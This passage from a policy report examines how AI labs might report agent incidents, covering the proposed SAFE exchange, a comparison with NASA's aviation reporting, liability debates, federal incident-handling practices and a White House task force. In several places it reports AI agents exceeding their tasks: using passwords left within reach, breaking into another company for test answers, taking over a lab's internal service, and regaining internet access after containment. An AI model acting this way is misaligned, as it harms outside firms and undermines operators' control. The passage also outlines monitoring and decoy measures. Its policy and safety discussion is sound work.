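| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs | Reports that it has removed the passwords and restricted the agent to its own login |

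The alliance itself would analyze the report. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), the review would cover the model and its safeguards, tools, monitoring, suppliers and human operators. In this case the model went beyond the limits of its task, but a person had also left passwords where it could find them.

Suppose three other members report agents that used passwords they had come across. SAFE could tell all its members about the pattern and publish resources such as the reusable tests, detection rules and recommended settings mentioned in the draft. One test might leave a fake password within an agent's reach, and a detection rule could raise an alert if the agent tried it. Another company could run the test that afternoon without knowing who had reported the problem.

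This would help with failures that have no patch. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says existing systems for disclosing software flaws don't suit an agent that finds and uses access it shouldn't have. He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes accounts of agents that tried to cross a boundary and failed.

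Among the 2026 cases, SAFE's deadlines would probably have mattered most in Google's. If Google had been a member, it would have had to send SAFE a confidential report within days of hearing from the testing firm Irregular in late July, and probably publish an account by the end of August. Google confirmed the break-ins on September 18. Anthropic published within a week of finding its cases, so the deadlines would have made little difference to them.

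### Still a draft

As of December 5, 2026, SAFE is still a proposal. The Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed it as the current request for comments in early September, and there is no public sign that the alliance has adopted or amended it since. The draft came out without a launch date or a way to file a report. SAFE has almost certainly received no reports, though confidential ones would leave no public trace.

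The alliance also has to decide who will run the exchange. The Linux Foundation promises independent governance in which no single vendor controls the findings. According to Axios, government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

### How closely SAFE follows NASA

The Linux Foundation cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as a model for SAFE, but wrongly describes it as a system for analyzing flight accidents. ASRS excludes accidents and concentrates on mistakes that did no harm. SAFE would cover both near misses and completed break-ins, which makes it harder to copy NASA's protections.

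In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official and licensed commercial pilot, compares SAFE with NASA's system for reporting aviation incidents. He once clipped the corner of restricted airspace because another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's instruction. He reported it to NASA because the agency was a public body that couldn't punish him and had no commercial interest in the outcome. SAFE has no equivalent to NASA, since its reports would go to an alliance of companies, some of them competitors.

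Accascina is also concerned about who would decide what to publish. He proposes that SAFE keep the reports confidential but publish the lessons by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions that others can review. The company involved could correct errors or point out a danger, but could not decide alone that publication was unsafe. This seems sensible, because a company might easily confuse a risk to the public with a risk to its reputation.

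The biggest difference is immunity. A pilot who reports an inadvertent mistake to NASA can avoid a penalty, but under the SAFE draft, "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", as quoted in *flight recorders without immunity* by the AI company TinyFish. TinyFish argues that cautious companies will stay silent because a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the records that members preserve to help others learn.

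The hypothetical lab from the first chapter faced a burden of 7 for sharing a lesson. Reporting a near miss anonymously would remove the embarrassment and cut that burden to 5. If the lab also had to publish an account within 30 days, much of the embarrassment would return.

Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies want to share. Enthusiasm among companies that have joined is weak evidence that the labs that haven't would share too. The alliance is counting on the cybersecurity industry's habit of exchanging threat information. But a company that reports to SAFE would often be describing its own mistake, whereas a bank that warns others about a malicious server is describing a criminal's behavior.

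There are good reasons not to offer immunity, however. The FAA could waive pilots' penalties because it had the power to impose them, and the alliance has no such power. Even NASA's rules would not protect a company whose agent had broken into another firm, because they exclude accidents and crimes, and a break-in is much closer to either than to a pilot missing an assigned altitude. Immunity would also hurt victims if a company could escape their claims by filing a report.

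Liability gives companies a reason to prevent break-ins. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) considers a proposed framework in which government evaluators could test models but not block their release. It identifies liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbor, as the backstop for the framework's other duties. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores adds that it would be hard to persuade lawmakers to give AI companies immunity after the summer's disclosures. He also notes that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft on radar without a report, whereas an AI oversight body would depend on what companies chose to reveal.

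A narrower protection could preserve most of both benefits. Congress could bar courts and regulators from using a SAFE report about a near miss as evidence, but let them establish the same facts from other sources. Victims of actual break-ins would keep all their claims. The retailer in the example could then report the failed login without the report being used as evidence against it, and would still be fully liable if its agent later got into the supplier's server.

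### The federal practices of October 16

On October 16, 2026, NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) jointly published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while training or testing AI agents. ExecutiveGov explains that the document calls AI "super intelligence" because an executive order had told agencies to adopt that term. The National Law Review describes the practices in detail.

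| Stage | Practices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls<br>2. Prepare staff and the organization | Give each agent only the access it needs, and hold drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Test and protect the monitors | Plant decoys that raise an alert if an escaped agent touches them |
| Respond | 5. Preserve and analyze evidence<br>6. Stop the unwanted activity | Keep logs that the agent can't alter, and pause similar agents |
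| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting | Replay the incident to check that the new controls would catch it |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify the government<br>10. Share information publicly | Send the victim's security team a timeline and transcripts |

The seventh practice might have helped OpenAI in July, when agents got back onto the internet a day after the company resumed its hacking tests. Replaying the agents' earlier actions might have shown that the rebuilt software service would not stop them.

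The document also defines a "control incident" as one in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise either the limits their operator has set on the task or the measures that keep people in control. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The word "uninstructed" excludes some serious failures. If an attacker hides a command in a web page and the agent follows it, the agencies treat the action as instructed, even though the agent's owner never wanted it. The SAFE draft applies regardless of intent, so the two channels would collect somewhat different cases.

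| Event | Control incident under the federal definition? | Reportable under the SAFE draft? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into another company to find the answers to a test | Yes | Yes |
| An agent takes over its own lab's internal software service | Yes | Perhaps, as a near miss |
| An agent makes a payment that nobody authorized | Yes, if the payment is significant | Probably not, unless it also breached a system or confidential information |
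| Hidden text tricks an agent into sending out confidential files | No, because an attacker instructed it | Yes |

The federal definition has the important advantage of clearly covering what OpenAI found on July 5, six days before its agents attacked Hugging Face, while SAFE's main triggers mostly concern harm to outsiders. A good exchange would use both definitions.

After making any reports the law requires, companies can voluntarily send accounts of control incidents and near misses to specialist centers at NIST and the NSA. The agencies want these accounts to explain what the agent did without permission, why it did so, and which systems it compromised. They also advise companies to share lessons with model developers, test providers and infrastructure suppliers involved in the same work. This advice would encourage notices like the one Irregular sent its customers, but it is less clear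 that a lab would warn a competitor with which it shares no supplier.

NIST, like NASA, can't punish those who report to it, but labs would probably also want a written promise that regulators won't use their reports against them, like the one the FAA gives pilots. The National Law Review notes that the document does not address legal privilege and advises companies to involve their lawyers in investigations. Doing so could reduce how much information reaches other engineers.

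The National Law Review also expects the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable care. If it is right, a lab that ignored these voluntary practices could have trouble defending itself in court after an accident. That legal risk may change the labs' behavior more than the invitation to report. There is no public count of the reports the two centers have received.

### The White House reporting system

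The Trump administration has been less consistent about whether reporting is voluntary. In the week the practices came out, the leaders of its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies they would not tolerate delays in reporting. They called reporting a national security duty, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, but named no penalty and did not explain how anyone would check compliance.

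The charter that the task force adopted on October 15 gave it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and vice chair of the task force, is building a system for labs to give the government early warnings of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that two days later the chair, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting.

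CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that on November 12 Michael told the task force about progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information. The administration has not published those standards, and it is unclear whether the government would pass a lab's warning on to other labs.

Separating learning from punishment, as NASA and the FAA do, would be hard inside this task force. Its leaders include Andrew Ferguson, who also chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and days after the White House Accord the commission had taken steps toward legal action against AI companies over product safety. A lab might reasonably hesitate to send a candid report to a body that includes the head of an agency that could sue it.

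### Who would get the liability relief

Reports in November suggested that the task force wanted to reduce liability for companies that come forward, but the reports disagreed about which companies. The difference matters because a bank attacked by an AI agent is in a different position from the lab that built the agent.

Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* carries Bloomberg's account, which relied on an unnamed official. Bloomberg reported that the task force urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, to encourage AI companies to report. CNA, citing a spokesperson's statement, describes options to help critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. It mentions the reporting standards for AI developers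 separately.

The task force's statement supports CNA's version. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* quotes the task force as saying that "organizations that only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place" now face a changed environment. He reports that the task force encouraged regulators not to take enforcement action against companies whose defenses AI had overwhelmed. The relief therefore seems to be for victims, and there is no good evidence that a lab would receive it for reporting that its own agent had attacked someone.

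The task force has only made a recommendation, and no agency is publicly known to have adopted it. Even if regulators held back, a bank's customers could sue. The relief might also weaken a company's incentive to improve its defenses during those 12 months, although a regulator could still act against a company that had clearly been careless.

Protecting victims that report attacks could nonetheless help labs learn what their own agents have done. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A bank that fears a fine for weak security may keep a similar attack quiet, and the lab might never find out that its agent was involved.

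### What became of the AI ISAC

The Trump administration had proposed a more conventional channel a year before the break-ins. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the Department of Homeland Security to lead an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), a sector exchange like the banks' FS-ISAC. CyberScoop's *Trump AI plan pushes critical infrastructure to use AI for cyber defense* reports that the plan covered both using AI to defend important systems and protecting AI systems from attack. There is no public sign that the center has opened.

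The closest equivalent is Gold Eagle, a coordination group that the Treasury, Homeland Security and Defense departments run together. The White House announced it in July 2026 to bring AI developers together with providers of essential services, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). It mainly coordinates repairs when AI systems find flaws in other software. If a lab's model finds a flaw in software that hospitals use, Gold Eagle can help the hospitals fix it before attackers find it.

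Gold Eagle also hopes to receive information about how models behave, but that is a smaller part of its work. The think tank FDD (2026) warns that companies will hesitate to contribute if it exposes them to liability or antitrust claims. Congress tried to address the same worries for cyber threats with the 2015 Act.

Others still want a dedicated body. Gekker and colleagues call for trusted systems for sharing threat information, incident reports and security lessons among labs, other industries and government. Several of them work for Irregular, whose misconfigured test environment contributed to the break-ins, so the company has seen firsthand why such a channel is needed. Irregular also sells security services to labs and would benefit from a sharing center, but so would its competitors.

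In August, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) described a proposal to give AI the same federal status as sectors such as banking, with CISA as its lead agency. The government has not publicly adopted the proposal, and CISA's role in AI policy looks uncertain. The agency helped write the October practices but has no seat on the task force. Experts cited in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said CISA's absence could hamper work with the companies that run critical infrastructure.

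AI companies don't have to wait for this designation. Banks built and paid for FS-ISAC themselves after a presidential directive encouraged them to, and the labs could do the same by opening the FMF to more companies or by joining SAFE.
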